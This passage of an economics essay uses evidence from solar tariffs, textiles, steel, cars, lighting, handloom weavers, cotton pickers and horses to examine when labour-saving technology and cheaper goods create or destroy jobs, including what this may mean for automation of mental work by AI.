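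Second, Gerarden and colleagues modeled the manufacturers. In the model, each manufacturer decides how much to sell in the United States, knowing that its sales affect the price, and fills its orders from whichever of its factories is cheapest after tariffs. The model predicts that the government would collect $1.40 billion from the 2012 and 2014 duties between 2014 and 2020. Customs records show $1.43 billion, a figure the researchers had not used to fit the model.

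They then compared the market under the actual tariffs with a simulation of the same years without them to measure pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in prices. They estimated that a 10 per cent tariff raised wholesale panel prices by 4.4 per cent under the 2014 duties and by 6.7 per cent from 2018, when makers had fewer places where they could produce panels tariff-free. Americans bought fewer panels because of the higher prices.

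The table gives the effect on employment in job-years (one job lasting one year). It also includes a simulation in which the government drops the tariffs and pays American factories seven cents per watt of panels they make, a subsidy that a 2022 law later introduced.

| Change over 2014–2020, compared with neither policy | Tariffs | Subsidy to US panel makers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing job-years | +106,200 | +59,400 |
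| Installation job-years | −433,800 | +6,100 |
| Manufacturing wages, billion dollars | +6.4 | +3.6 |
| Installation wages, billion dollars | −20.1 | +0.3 |

Installers lost about four times as many job-years from the tariffs as manufacturers gained. Over seven years, the loss averages about 62,000 installation jobs at any one time. The subsidy attracts panel manufacturing to the United States without raising the price of panels, so neither group loses. It adds few installation jobs because it lowers the price only slightly.

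Homeowners usually buy a complete system from an installer, who may charge a margin on the panels. In *The Incidence of the US-China Solar Trade War*, Wang and Houde (2026) study smaller systems and model both the panel makers and the installers. They find that the tariffs helped American manufacturers a little and hurt installers a great deal. They also estimate a pass-through above one, which they attribute to imperfect competition. Pass-through can exceed one if sellers add a percentage to their costs. For example, an installer who always charges 20 per cent over cost will add 120 dollars to the bill when panels cost 100 dollars more.

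If margins work the same way when costs fall, cheaper panels save homeowners more than they save the installer, and prices can fall even where competition is weak. The higher pass-through does not contradict the estimates by Gerarden and colleagues, which concern wholesale prices across the whole market. It also does not directly measure the effect on jobs, because an installation company's loss may not mean a proportional loss for its workers.

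### What the job figures assume

The estimate of 433,800 lost job-years assumes that panels and installers are complements, so it cannot test whether they are. For each year, Gerarden and colleagues divided the number of jobs in installation, sales and distribution by the capacity of the panels shipped. They multiplied the result by the capacity that, in their model, the tariffs prevented Americans from buying. Each megawatt (a million watts) lost in a given year therefore eliminates the same amount of work. This is equivalent to setting S, the ease of replacing installers' time with extra panels, to zero.

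By the complement formula, a one per cent fall in panel prices raises demand for installers by 1.44 − S per cent. (The panel elasticity of 1.44 equals k × e + (1 − k) × S, so subtracting S leaves k × (e − S).) If S is 0.5, installers gain about two thirds as much as in the fixed-proportions calculation. They would lose only if S were above 1.44, which seems unlikely for a single roof, because somebody has to carry and wire every panel.

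Substitution is easier across the whole industry, because a panel in a field needs much less labour than one on a house. The difference can be calculated from SEIA's census figures for 2020.

| US, 2020 | Capacity installed | Installation jobs | Jobs per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 14.0 gigawatts | 29,400 | 2.1 |
| Homes, businesses and community schemes | 5.2 gigawatts | 125,200 | 24 |

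Solar farms accounted for 73 per cent of the capacity but only 19 per cent of the installation jobs, so the number of jobs that a tariff destroys depends on which buyers it deters. Gerarden and colleagues use the average number of jobs per megawatt for all systems. In the extreme case where all the lost capacity would have been solar farms, the ratios for 2020 would reduce the loss to roughly 100,000 job-years, about as many as manufacturing gained. The true loss is probably between that figure and their estimate. A tariff tends to raise the total price of a solar farm by a larger percentage than that of a rooftop system, because panels are a larger part of a farm's cost, but homeowners may also be sensitive to price.

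The manufacturing gain of 106,200 job-years may be too high for a similar reason. If the job count covers the whole manufacturing category, it includes people who make mounting structures and other equipment. A tariff on panels doesn't create work for them and, if anything, reduces it, because it leads Americans to install fewer systems.

Both figures also leave out the rest of the economy. An electrician who does not find work installing solar panels may wire new houses instead, and someone who takes a job in a panel factory may have left another factory. Gerarden and colleagues describe their results as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and an upper bound on the effect once other industries adjust.

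Subsidies also affected the result. For most of the period, a federal tax credit paid 30 per cent of the cost of a solar system, and many investors could deduct the cost from their taxable income early. Gerarden and colleagues treat all subsidies together as a 40 per cent discount on panels. The elasticity of 1.44 therefore describes a heavily subsidised market, and buyers might have responded differently to a price cut without subsidies. Policy changes affected employment as well, as in California, which lost about 1,000 solar jobs in 2024 after changing its rules for home systems, according to IREC.

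With these allowances, the tariff evidence supports the claim that cheap panels created installation work, but it is a much weaker guide to how many jobs they created.

### Panel makers in the rest of the world

An elasticity above one also means that higher productivity can increase employment at the panel makers. If wages are the whole cost of a panel, as in the earlier worked example, doubling productivity halves the price. With an elasticity of 1.44, buyers then want 2.7 times as many panels, and the factories need 36 per cent more workers.

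Real panels also require silicon, silver and machinery, so the outcome depends on how much of the saving comes from labour. The elasticity describes American buyers, and other countries may differ. But the estimate gives no reason to expect that rising productivity reduced panel-making employment worldwide. It suggests that makers and installers may both have gained, as in the row of that example where e was 4.

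If so, geography partly explains the difference between makers and installers in the United States. A factory can ship panels across the Pacific, but installers have to work where the customer lives. American solar manufacturing jobs grew slowly while most of the growth in panel making took place in Asia. Comparing the two American occupations therefore mixes the effects of cheap panels and trade, which exaggerates the contrast between the direct case and the complement case.

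### Fewer installers per megawatt

Installers gain from cheaper panels only as long as each new system takes roughly the same amount of their time, and that amount has been falling. In 2020 Americans installed a record 19.2 gigawatts with 6.7 per cent fewer solar workers than the year before. SEIA attributes most of the job losses to the pandemic, but it also reports that capacity per installation worker rose 19 per cent on homes, 32 per cent on solar farms and 2 per cent on commercial and similar projects.

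These gains had several causes. Companies sold home systems online instead of sending salespeople door to door, and people who were stuck at home needed less persuading. A boom in house building left solar companies short of skilled workers, so they had to manage with fewer. The average solar farm nearly doubled in size, to 43 megawatts, which spread the fixed work of each project over more panels. Only some of this is a lasting improvement in how people install panels. But remote selling shows that jobs created by cheap panels can disappear when a different technology takes over part of the work.

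The growing share of solar farms reduces labour per megawatt even if nobody works any faster. Solar farms accounted for about 65 per cent of panels installed over the 2010s and 73 per cent of the capacity installed in 2020. At 2020 labour ratios, that change alone cuts average installation jobs per megawatt by 18 per cent.

Projections suggest that the number of workers per megawatt has continued to fall. In 2020 the industry employed about 12 people for each megawatt installed that year, including manufacturing, sales and maintenance staff. pv magazine (2026) reports an estimate that it would need about 355,000 workers by late 2026 to install 60 to 70 gigawatts, or 5 to 6 per megawatt. It would then be installing more than three times as much as in 2020 with about one and a half times as many people.

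Automation could go furthest on solar farms. Machines that lift panels and set them on their frames already work on some large sites, where the ground is fairly level and the same movement repeats thousands of times. Solar farms had 19 per cent of installation jobs in 2020, so fully automating the work there would have left about four in five installers' jobs unautomated. Roofs differ in shape, slope and wiring, so automating rooftop installation may have to wait for general-purpose robots. But if automation makes solar farms cheaper relative to rooftop systems, some demand could move to the farms, and rooftop installers would lose work even if their own jobs were not automated.

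### When installations stop growing

Installers' work depends on how many panels people put up each year. Once annual installations level off, installation jobs stop growing, even though the total number of panels keeps rising. If each megawatt also takes less and less labour to install, the number of jobs falls.

Europe may be close to this point. *EU solar workforce expected to fall 12% by 2030* (Ojha, 2026) reports a forecast by the trade association SolarPower Europe that solar employment in the European Union will fall from 874,000 full-time jobs in 2025 to 766,000 in 2030. Jobs in deployment, which includes installation, would fall by 22 per cent, from 742,000 to 578,000, while annual installations stay near their present level. The forecast therefore implies that deploying the same amount of new capacity will take about 22 per cent less labour in 2030 than in 2025. Annual installations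 would have to grow by about 5 per cent a year to keep the same number of people in work.

The slowdown is milder worldwide. IRENA and the International Labour Organization report that renewable energy installations reached a record in 2024 while jobs grew by only 2.3 per cent, to 16.6 million. They name growing automation as one cause, along with geopolitical and economic tensions, but do not say how much each contributed. The jobs figure covers wind, hydropower and biofuels as well as solar, so it is weak evidence about solar installers.

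In the United States, solar installation and project development employed 171,533 people in 2016, according to PV Tech, and only 4 per cent more in 2024. Total solar employment rose by 672 jobs in 2024 and probably fell in 2025. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* cites a Department of Energy estimate that solar power generation lost about 11,100 jobs that year, or 3 per cent, though the estimate uses a wider definition than IREC's.

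The reasons for the decline in 2025 are disputed. The business group E2 found that clean energy as a whole lost 36,949 jobs that year, and it blames the Trump administration's policies (Willis 2026, *Trump policies prompt 37,000 lost clean energy jobs in US*). Congress cut back the industry's tax credits in the middle of the year. But Spector (2026), in *US clean energy jobs fell in 2025*, points out that employment fell across the whole energy sector, and that clean energy's losses were roughly in proportion to its share of that sector.

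Meanwhile, pv magazine reports that 86 per cent of employers had at least some difficulty filling vacancies, and that the industry could be 53,000 workers short in 2026. Part of the urgency to hire came from the same change in the law, which gave developers a construction deadline of 4 July 2026. A rush to meet a deadline can leave companies short of installers for a year or two without creating lasting jobs.

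Cheaper panels are also unlikely to rescue installation jobs again, because buyers have little left to save on panels. The fall in price between 2010 and 2020 saved them $2.12 per watt, and free panels would save them only another $0.31 per watt.

Some of the work is moving to other tasks. Maintenance depends on the total number of panels, so SolarPower Europe expects it to keep growing, though it provided only 78,000 jobs in 2025. Batteries, which store solar power for the evening, have also created work. *Solar and storage accounted for nearly 1 million EU jobs in 2025* (Sánchez Molina, 2026) gives totals that imply about 108,000 battery storage jobs in the European Union. IREC reports that American employment in energy storage grew by 3,905 jobs in 2024, nearly six times the increase in solar.

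## Textiles, steel and cars: when demand stops growing fast enough

The solar figures cover only about fifteen years, which is too short to show how buyers respond after a good has been getting cheaper for generations. The records for cloth, steel and cars are much longer. These industries are also clearer examples of the direct case, because machines made their own workers more productive.

### Growth, then decline

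*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) uses figures for American cotton textiles from the early nineteenth century, steel from 1860 and motor vehicles from 1910. It calculates consumption per person by adding net imports to output, measured in yards, tons and vehicles, and dividing by population. These consumption figures are not adjusted for quality, so a car sold in 2007 counts the same as one sold in 1910. The employment figures count only production workers.

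All three industries gained workers for decades and then lost them. In 1958 more than 300,000 production workers still had jobs in American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth, and more than half a million worked in basic steelmaking. By 2011 only 16,000 were left in the mills and 100,000 in steel. Employment in car making seems to have peaked nearly a century later than in textiles.

The speed of technical progress doesn't explain why employment in textiles and steel rose and then fell. In a later summary, Bessen notes that productivity in each industry grew about as fast while employment was rising as while it was falling. This counts against Acemoglu and Restrepo's suggestion that technology raises demand for labour when productivity grows fast and lowers it when the gains are small.

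During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as many hours of work. Productivity was still rising in the late twentieth century, but this no longer led Americans to buy much more cloth.

### Why elasticity falls

Bessen's explanation builds on the work of Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that cheaper stone would attract buyers with new uses for it, such as paving roads. Cloth also has many uses, and people value some more than others. A first set of clothes, for example, is worth much more to them than curtains. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price, so when the price falls, they also buy it for uses that were not quite worth it before.

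Suppose a town has 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10 dollars. At 8 dollars a yard, people buy 20 yards. Weavers then become twice as productive, the price halves to 4 dollars, and people buy 60 yards. Sales have tripled and each yard takes half as long, so the mills need 50 per cent more hours of weaving. Productivity doubles again, the price falls to 2 dollars, and people buy 80 yards. Sales have grown by only a third, so the mills need a third fewer hours. After one more doubling, people buy 90 yards, and hours fall by another 44 per cent.

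Elasticity falls because the town buys more cloth each time, so the same number of extra yards is a smaller percentage increase, and because there are fewer uses left to add. Eventually buyers have most of what they want and further price cuts add little to sales, which economists call saturation. According to Bessen, the average American adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century, but by the middle of the twentieth most people had full closets.

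In reality the values of different uses are not spread evenly. Bessen assumes a lognormal distribution, in which most uses are worth fairly little and a few are worth far more. Bessen proves that, for this and several other common distributions, demand is elastic at high enough prices and inelastic at low enough ones. But the result depends on the distribution. If every halving of the price increased the number of uses by the same percentage, demand would never saturate.

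### The same gain, early and late

Bessen fitted the model to each industry and calculated the elasticity at the start and end of the data:

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The fitted curve for cotton also shows the effect of doubling productivity at different stages. The next table starts from 1810 and assumes, as Bessen does, that the price relative to wages falls in proportion to productivity.

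| Doubling of productivity | Cloth bought per person, yards | Change in hours of work per head of population |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.04 to 3.99 | +92% |
| Second | 3.99 to 11.9 | +49% |
| Third | 11.9 to 28.0 | +17% |
| Fourth | 28.0 to 52.4 | −6% |
| Fifth | 52.4 to 80.6 | −23% |
| Seventh | 105 to 121 | −42% |
| Ninth | 129 to 132 | −49% |

The amount of work nearly doubles with the first doubling of productivity, peaks when productivity is about nine times its 1810 level, and nearly halves with the ninth doubling. Judging by Bessen's growth rates, the mills probably reached nine times the 1810 level around 1860.

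Yet the mills kept adding workers for the rest of the century because the population was growing. On the fitted curve, hours of mill work per person fell by about a quarter between 1860 and 1900, but the population grew to nearly two and a half times its 1860 size, so total hours rose by about 80 per cent. An industry can keep hiring long after demand per person has become inelastic if the number of customers rises fast enough. Few rich countries can expect such rapid population growth today.

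### How much was due to imports

Saturated demand caused only part of the fall from 300,000 textile workers to 16,000, because Americans also began to buy clothes made abroad. Bessen estimated how many jobs would have disappeared even without imports, as productivity grew faster than demand.

| Production jobs lost | Actual | Predicted from productivity and demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, 1950–2011 | 334,000 | 238,000 | 71% |
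| Steel, 1950–2011 | 450,000 | 361,000 | 80% |
| Textiles, 1995–2011 | 104,000 | 36,000 | 35% |

Most of the losses since 1950 therefore fit the saturation account, but most of the textile losses since 1995 do not. In the model, textile employment in 2011 would have been 98,000 without imports and other outside causes. Imported cloth did relatively little of the damage. Foreign factories did more by making clothes from foreign cloth, which took away the American mills' customers. Bessen's measure of consumption doesn't count the cloth in those clothes, so the demand estimates for textiles stop in 1995. The steel estimates stop in 1982 for a similar reason.

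Even the 71 per cent may include some effect of trade. If foreign competition closed the least efficient mills first, average productivity would have risen without any new technology.

### Rising incomes and other causes

People also bought more cloth because they were richer, but Bessen argues that prices changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell by a factor of roughly a thousand.

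The model doesn't fully separate the effects of price and income. It uses the price of cloth relative to wages, so a pay rise and a price cut count as the same thing. Bessen tested whether income had any further effect and found none that was statistically significant. But the margin of error for cotton is so wide that income could have almost no effect on demand or about twice the effect of price. For cars, adding the income term lowers the estimated elasticity of early demand far below 6.77.

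As with solar panels, surges in demand could also distort the estimates. Bessen checked for this by replacing measured productivity with the calendar year. The predictions were similar for textiles and steel, but less so for cars. This check can't rule out other steady trends, such as the spread of roads and petrol stations, which also made people want cars while cars were getting cheaper.

For early cotton, the economic historian Robert Zevin guessed an elasticity of about 2.5, close to Bessen's figure, though he thought the growing population of the American West was the main cause of the boom. The exact elasticities are uncertain, and Bessen calls them "very rough", but the decline is much harder to dispute because it is visible in the consumption figures even without a model.

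### Three successful industries

Textiles, steel and cars all became huge industries, which could not have happened if demand for them had been weak from the start, so studies of such industries will tend to find elastic early demand. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen acknowledges that not all industries followed this path, and that the "leading industries" were by definition the ones that grew quickly. The three cases show that a labour-saving technology can add jobs for generations, but not how often it does. Blien and colleagues, who did not choose industries for their success, generally found inelastic demand.

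Bessen also tested the model on computers. If long productivity growth has left demand for manufactured goods closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should have been worse for jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Data from 227 American industries between 1984 and 2007 fit that prediction. In the simplest comparison, computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 per cent of employment a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1 per cent a year in other industries. But the gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it becomes a loss when Bessen allows for lasting differences between industries. A third method, which uses the greater ease of computerising desk jobs, finds a clear gain outside manufacturing. The evidence that manufacturing did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that computers created jobs in services.

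Studies of whole economies are less encouraging, at least in the short run. Kindberg-Hanlon, in *The Technology-Employment Trade-Off*, estimates that when technology raises labour productivity by 10 per cent, employment falls within a year by 2 per cent in advanced economies and by 1 per cent in poorer ones. The larger loss in advanced economies is consistent with their markets being closer to saturation, though they differ from poorer economies in many other ways. A year is also a short time for prices to fall and buyers to find new uses.

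### Whether anyone could have known

Bessen's model follows employment closely over many decades, but with hindsight. The cotton curve levels off at about 133 yards per person a year, and that ceiling can be estimated only because Americans had almost reached it by 1995. Someone with figures only up to 1850 would have seen strongly elastic demand and had little basis for estimating where demand would level off.

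Bessen observes that past predictions of technological unemployment consistently missed major new uses of technology and the demand they created. When people find a new use for a product, demand that looked nearly saturated can become elastic again. A new rival product reduces demand for the existing one, as aluminium may have done with steel since the 1970s.

### Lighting

Artificial light is a useful check on Bessen's account because people buy it as a service and its history is even longer. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, traced the price and use of light in Britain from the tallow candles of the early eighteenth century to modern electric bulbs. They measured light in lumen-hours. An old 60-watt bulb gives off roughly a million lumen-hours in 1,400 hours. The last column below is their price multiplied by their consumption figure.

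| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (2000 pounds) | Light used per person, thousand lumen-hours | Spending per person (2000 pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 34 |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 64 |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 56 |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 13,000 | 33 |

In the nineteenth century the price of light fell by 97 per cent and people spent seven times as much on it. In the twentieth century the price fell by 99 per cent, but spending fell by about half, even though incomes rose fivefold.

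Fouquet and Pearson separately estimated how price and income affected the use of light. The price elasticity was about 1.2 from the mid-eighteenth century until the 1840s, rose to 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped below one around 1900 and was about 0.5 by the middle of the twentieth century. In the 1880s and 1890s, a 10 per cent rise in income went with about 33 per cent more use.

The rise in elasticity before its fall does not fit Bessen's model, in which elasticity only declines as a good gets cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light had to become good and cheap enough before it changed how people lived. A few candles let a household finish its chores. Gas lamps, and from the 1860s paraffin lamps for poorer homes, made it practical to work, study and socialise at night, and those activities required more light. After its later decline, the elasticity recovered to about 0.8 in the 1990s,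 then fell back to 0.6.

The peak is one of the less certain parts of this history. Fouquet and Pearson averaged elasticities from many overlapping fifty-year periods, so the figure for the 1860s includes data from several decades before and after. For about 1850 to 1870, their statistical tests could not confirm a stable relationship between light use, income and price, and they discarded strongly negative estimates of income elasticity. They accept that the elasticities may result from their method.

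Jeff Tsao and Paul Waide concluded instead from data on six continents that the price and income elasticities of demand for light are both close to one and stay there. Fouquet and Pearson checked this against the British totals. If both elasticities had been one, light use per person would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth, but it rose about 220-fold and then about 50-fold. Elasticities can therefore average close to one over two centuries even when demand is elastic for a long period and then inelastic for another.

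### Placing mental work on the curve

To judge where a kind of mental work stands, one would compare how much of it people buy now with how much they would use if it were nearly free. Most households need one tax return a year, however cheap accountants become. A small business that has never commissioned software might want dozens of programs if each cost a few dollars. It also matters how much people value the uses they don't yet pay for. A modest price cut will bring in a lot of work if many of those uses are worth just a little less than today's price, but even a large cut will not if most are worth almost nothing.

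Much mental work, like steel and cloth, is also used to produce something else. Companies order audits and contracts because their business requires them, so demand depends partly on how much that business grows and whether it stays in the country.

The more productivity rises, the more demand must grow to preserve jobs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most experiments in real workplaces find that AI raises productivity on particular tasks by 15 to 30 per cent. Customers would have to buy 15 to 30 per cent more of an occupation's output to keep employment the same if the whole occupation became that much more productive. If total spending on the service rises as its price falls, that is a useful sign that they will, unless rising incomes or a growing number of customers explains the increase.

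None of this helps workers if the service no longer needs them. Bessen looked at 271 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that only one, lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In 2019 Bessen expected AI to only partly automate most jobs over the next ten or twenty years because the AI of the time failed badly at many things people do, though that reason is weaker now.

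While demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster, but it also saturates demand sooner. Cotton mills took about fifty years to reach the point where further productivity gains reduced the work per head of population. If AI doubled the output of each worker in an occupation every three years, and demand followed the same curve, the occupation would reach that point in about ten years.

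## Complementary work that was later automated

Complementary workers can lose their jobs even while demand for the product keeps growing, if someone builds a machine that does their part too. Robots have only begun to replace solar installers, but other machines have already replaced handloom weavers, cotton pickers, working horses and many bank tellers. In all four of those cases, an earlier invention had increased or sustained demand for the same work for decades.

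### Handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795.

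Weavers still used handlooms, so each extra pound of yarn meant more work for them. Weaving was easy to learn, and people could do it at home with little equipment. Thousands took it up, including many hand spinners who had lost their work to spinning machines. In the 1780s and 1790s a weaver could earn as much as 40 shillings for a four-day week.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay, pence | Power looms |
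|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1801 | 164,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | almost none |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 75 | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | 100,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – |

The number of weavers grew for about forty years, but good pay lasted only about twenty. Acemoglu and Johnson, using a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, estimate that by 1820 weavers' pay bought about a quarter of what it had at its peak. Weavers also worked longer hours, perhaps 14 to 16 a day, six days a week, by the 1830s. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833, of which more than 4 went on loom repairs, rent and similar costs.

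Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse in pay to power looms, but much of it happened before power looms were common enough to cause it. By 1806, when handlooms still did almost all the weaving, pay had already dropped to 240 pence, from between 320 and 480 around 1800. The best power looms of the mid-1820s did the work of seven and a half handlooms. Even at that rate, the 2,400 power looms of 1813 would have replaced only 18,000 weavers, and the 14,150 of 1820 about 106,000. The influx of new weavers and wartime disruption of trade probably contributed more to the early losses. When displaced workers can easily move into a complementary trade, their competition can drive down its high pay before anyone automates it.

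From the 1820s, power looms threatened handloom weavers' jobs as well as their pay. The number of handloom weavers held steady until 1831, then fell by five-sixths in under twenty years. Factory employment grew, but the owners of the new weaving sheds mostly wanted women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily.

The historian David Landes thought so many weavers stayed for so long because they would have had to give up their independence in a factory. Acemoglu and Johnson add that there were few other jobs to go to. In 1820 cotton factories employed 126,000 people in total, about half the number of handloom weavers, and no other industry nearby was booming.

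Riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779, because growing trade soon absorbed the people who lost their work, largely into weaving. According to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, many economists of the time had concluded from this that machinery would be just as painless everywhere else. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that view in a new chapter, "On Machinery". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, though no known document proves it.

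The boom in weaving also gave inventors a reason to automate it. While yarn was scarce, a much faster loom would have stood idle. Once yarn was cheap and plentiful, weaving became the bottleneck. The reverse had happened earlier in the century, when improved handlooms increased demand for yarn and so encouraged people to invent spinning machines. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, only a few years after Crompton's mule. But power looms were still hardly faster than handlooms in the first decade of the 1800s, so they didn't threaten weavers' jobs until engineers had made them work well.

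### Cotton pickers

British mills needed raw cotton, but the slow work of picking out the seeds by hand limited supply from the American South until Eli Whitney's cotton gin mechanized it in 1793. People still had to plant, weed and pick the crop, which grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, according to the historian Stanley Chapman, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote. Cheap cleaning caused only part of this growth, since cheap spinning also increased demand for the same field work.

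That work fell mainly on enslaved people. US censuses counted about 700,000 of them in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860, though many did other work. Slave owners took the gains, and higher demand for enslaved people's labour made their lives worse. Acemoglu and Johnson point to the increasing intensity of slavery and the forced migration of people across the Deep South. This is the most extreme case of demand for labour rising while workers got no share of the benefit. After slavery ended in 1865, many Black families grew cotton as sharecroppers, farming a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop.

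Inventors patented the first mechanical cotton pickers in 1850, and more than 1,800 patents followed over the next century, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* traces designs that sucked the cotton off the plant back to 1859, and the manufacturer International Harvester was still testing one in 1922. In 1910 a popular magazine reported that the average grower was sure Black pickers would always be better than any machine.

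John Rust demonstrated a successful mechanical cotton picker in Mississippi in 1936. Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention* recounts that a newspaper in the state wanted the machine sunk in the Mississippi River, because people feared it would put millions out of work. Growers adopted mechanical pickers widely only after the Second World War, about 150 years after the gin. The Department of Commerce counted 807,000 sharecroppers and tenants in the South's ten leading cotton states in 1950, and 113,000 in 1970.

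Many pickers had better alternatives than the weavers did. During both world wars, defence jobs in the North drew Black sharecroppers off the land, and the South's rural Black population fell by 21 per cent in the 1940s. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, used a statistical model of the labour market for pickers to estimate that 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking was due to rising wages outside farming and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting.

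The estimate is an average, and it does not mean that four in five pickers left by choice. Heinicke and Grove, in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, also note that growers in the West relied partly on migrants and on Mexicans whom the US government brought in temporarily, while most pickers in the South lived there. Still, the estimate suggests that automation does much less harm when other employers are already competing for the workers.

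### Horses

Railways made long-distance transport cheap, and coach horses on the same routes soon lost their work. *A horse-drawn society?* (richardjohnbr, 2008), a history blog post based partly on research by F. M. L. Thompson, reports that 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, the year the railway between them opened. A year later there were four, and two years after that only one. Doncaster, a staging post on the road north, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845.

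Trains stopped at stations, and passengers and freight still had to get to and from them. Thompson compared railways without carts and carriages to "stranded whales". Between 1851 and 1901 the number of horses in commercial passenger transport in Britain rose from 103,000 to 464,000, and the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000. Growing towns and rising incomes must account for some of the increase, since horses also carried people and goods that never travelled by train.

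The Victorian Web gives US census figures of 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910. Most of them worked on farms, which railways could help by carrying crops to distant buyers.

The people who bred and sold horses gained when horses were scarce, while the horses themselves received feed and stabling. The London and South Western Railway paid about £44 for a horse in 1867 and £55 for a similar one in 1872.

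Motor vehicles ended the boom in the early twentieth century, roughly eighty years after it began. The number of freight horses in Britain was still rising in 1911, when there were 832,000. The decline on American farms took decades, because early tractors were huge and could plough but could not work between rows of growing plants. A tractor that could do this went on sale in 1924. In 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. According to Lowrey's article, which DeLong quotes, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell 97 per cent, from 26,493,000 in 1915 to 700,000 a century later.

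The people who drove the horses fared much better than the horses, since a motor van still needed a driver. Britain had more than twice as many road transport workers as railway workers until after 1891. Road workers were still the largest group of transport workers in the early twentieth century, when some of them drove electric trams.

### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief argued that human labour could lose its role in production, as horses had. The best-known version of this argument is a chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints the chapter.

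Leontief accepted that machines had been good for workers for two centuries. They replaced physical effort, but people had to guide them, and more complicated machines required more skilled mental work. Competition between employers then raised wages. Mental work complemented mechanical power, but Leontief argued that computers replace mental work too. He thought a machine could, in principle, replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that labour's role would shrink as the horse's had.

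Leontief rejected the objection that workers can always keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. He said farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats, but only for a while, because tractors kept improving and a horse has to eat. The history of horses supports his argument, since farmers went on replacing them between 1910 and 1930 even though the price of hay fell by half, which made horses cheaper to keep.

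Leontief also expected services to grow more slowly as they came to make up most of the economy, while computers continued to reduce the labour that services needed. Leontief thought the solution would have to be political, with shorter working hours and incomes that did not depend entirely on wages, and joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief had already written that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and vote. So Leontief claimed that markets would not prevent people from sharing the horses' fate, but not that people would share it.

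The unemployment Leontief feared did not arrive. Conversable Economist (2016), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, notes that the American unemployment rate was above 10 per cent from September 1982 to June 1983, but 5.5 per cent or lower during several later periods. Taylor sees the effects of technology in disrupted careers and unequal wages instead. The low unemployment in those periods is good evidence against Leontief's timing but weaker evidence against the mechanism, because horse numbers also rose for decades after railways arrived.

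DeLong also points out in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* that cheaper goods did not protect horses, although the usual economic argument implies that they should have. Economists usually argue that cheaper goods leave customers with more money to spend on other things, and that this creates work for anyone a machine displaces.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, argue that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. They compared 330 American occupations and found that when an occupation's share of new job titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of a decade, it grew about 5 per cent faster over the next ten years. Total employment grew by 17.5 per cent between 1980 and 2007, and occupations with new titles accounted for about half of that growth. The correlation doesn't prove that new tasks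 caused the growth, since growth in an occupation may also lead to new titles.

Horses got new work too, such as pulling omnibuses to railway stations, though it was the same kind of work as before. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply therefore depends on people remaining better than machines at whatever comes next. They expect automation to correct itself in normal times, because it makes labour cheaper, which makes inventing new tasks for people more profitable. They accept that this could fail if inventing ways to automate work became permanently easier than inventing new tasks.

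In their 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the common argument that there will always be jobs because human wants are unlimited. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did not keep horses in work. They see a better reason to expect jobs to remain in people's wish to deal with other people, for example in restaurants and classrooms. They add that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt.

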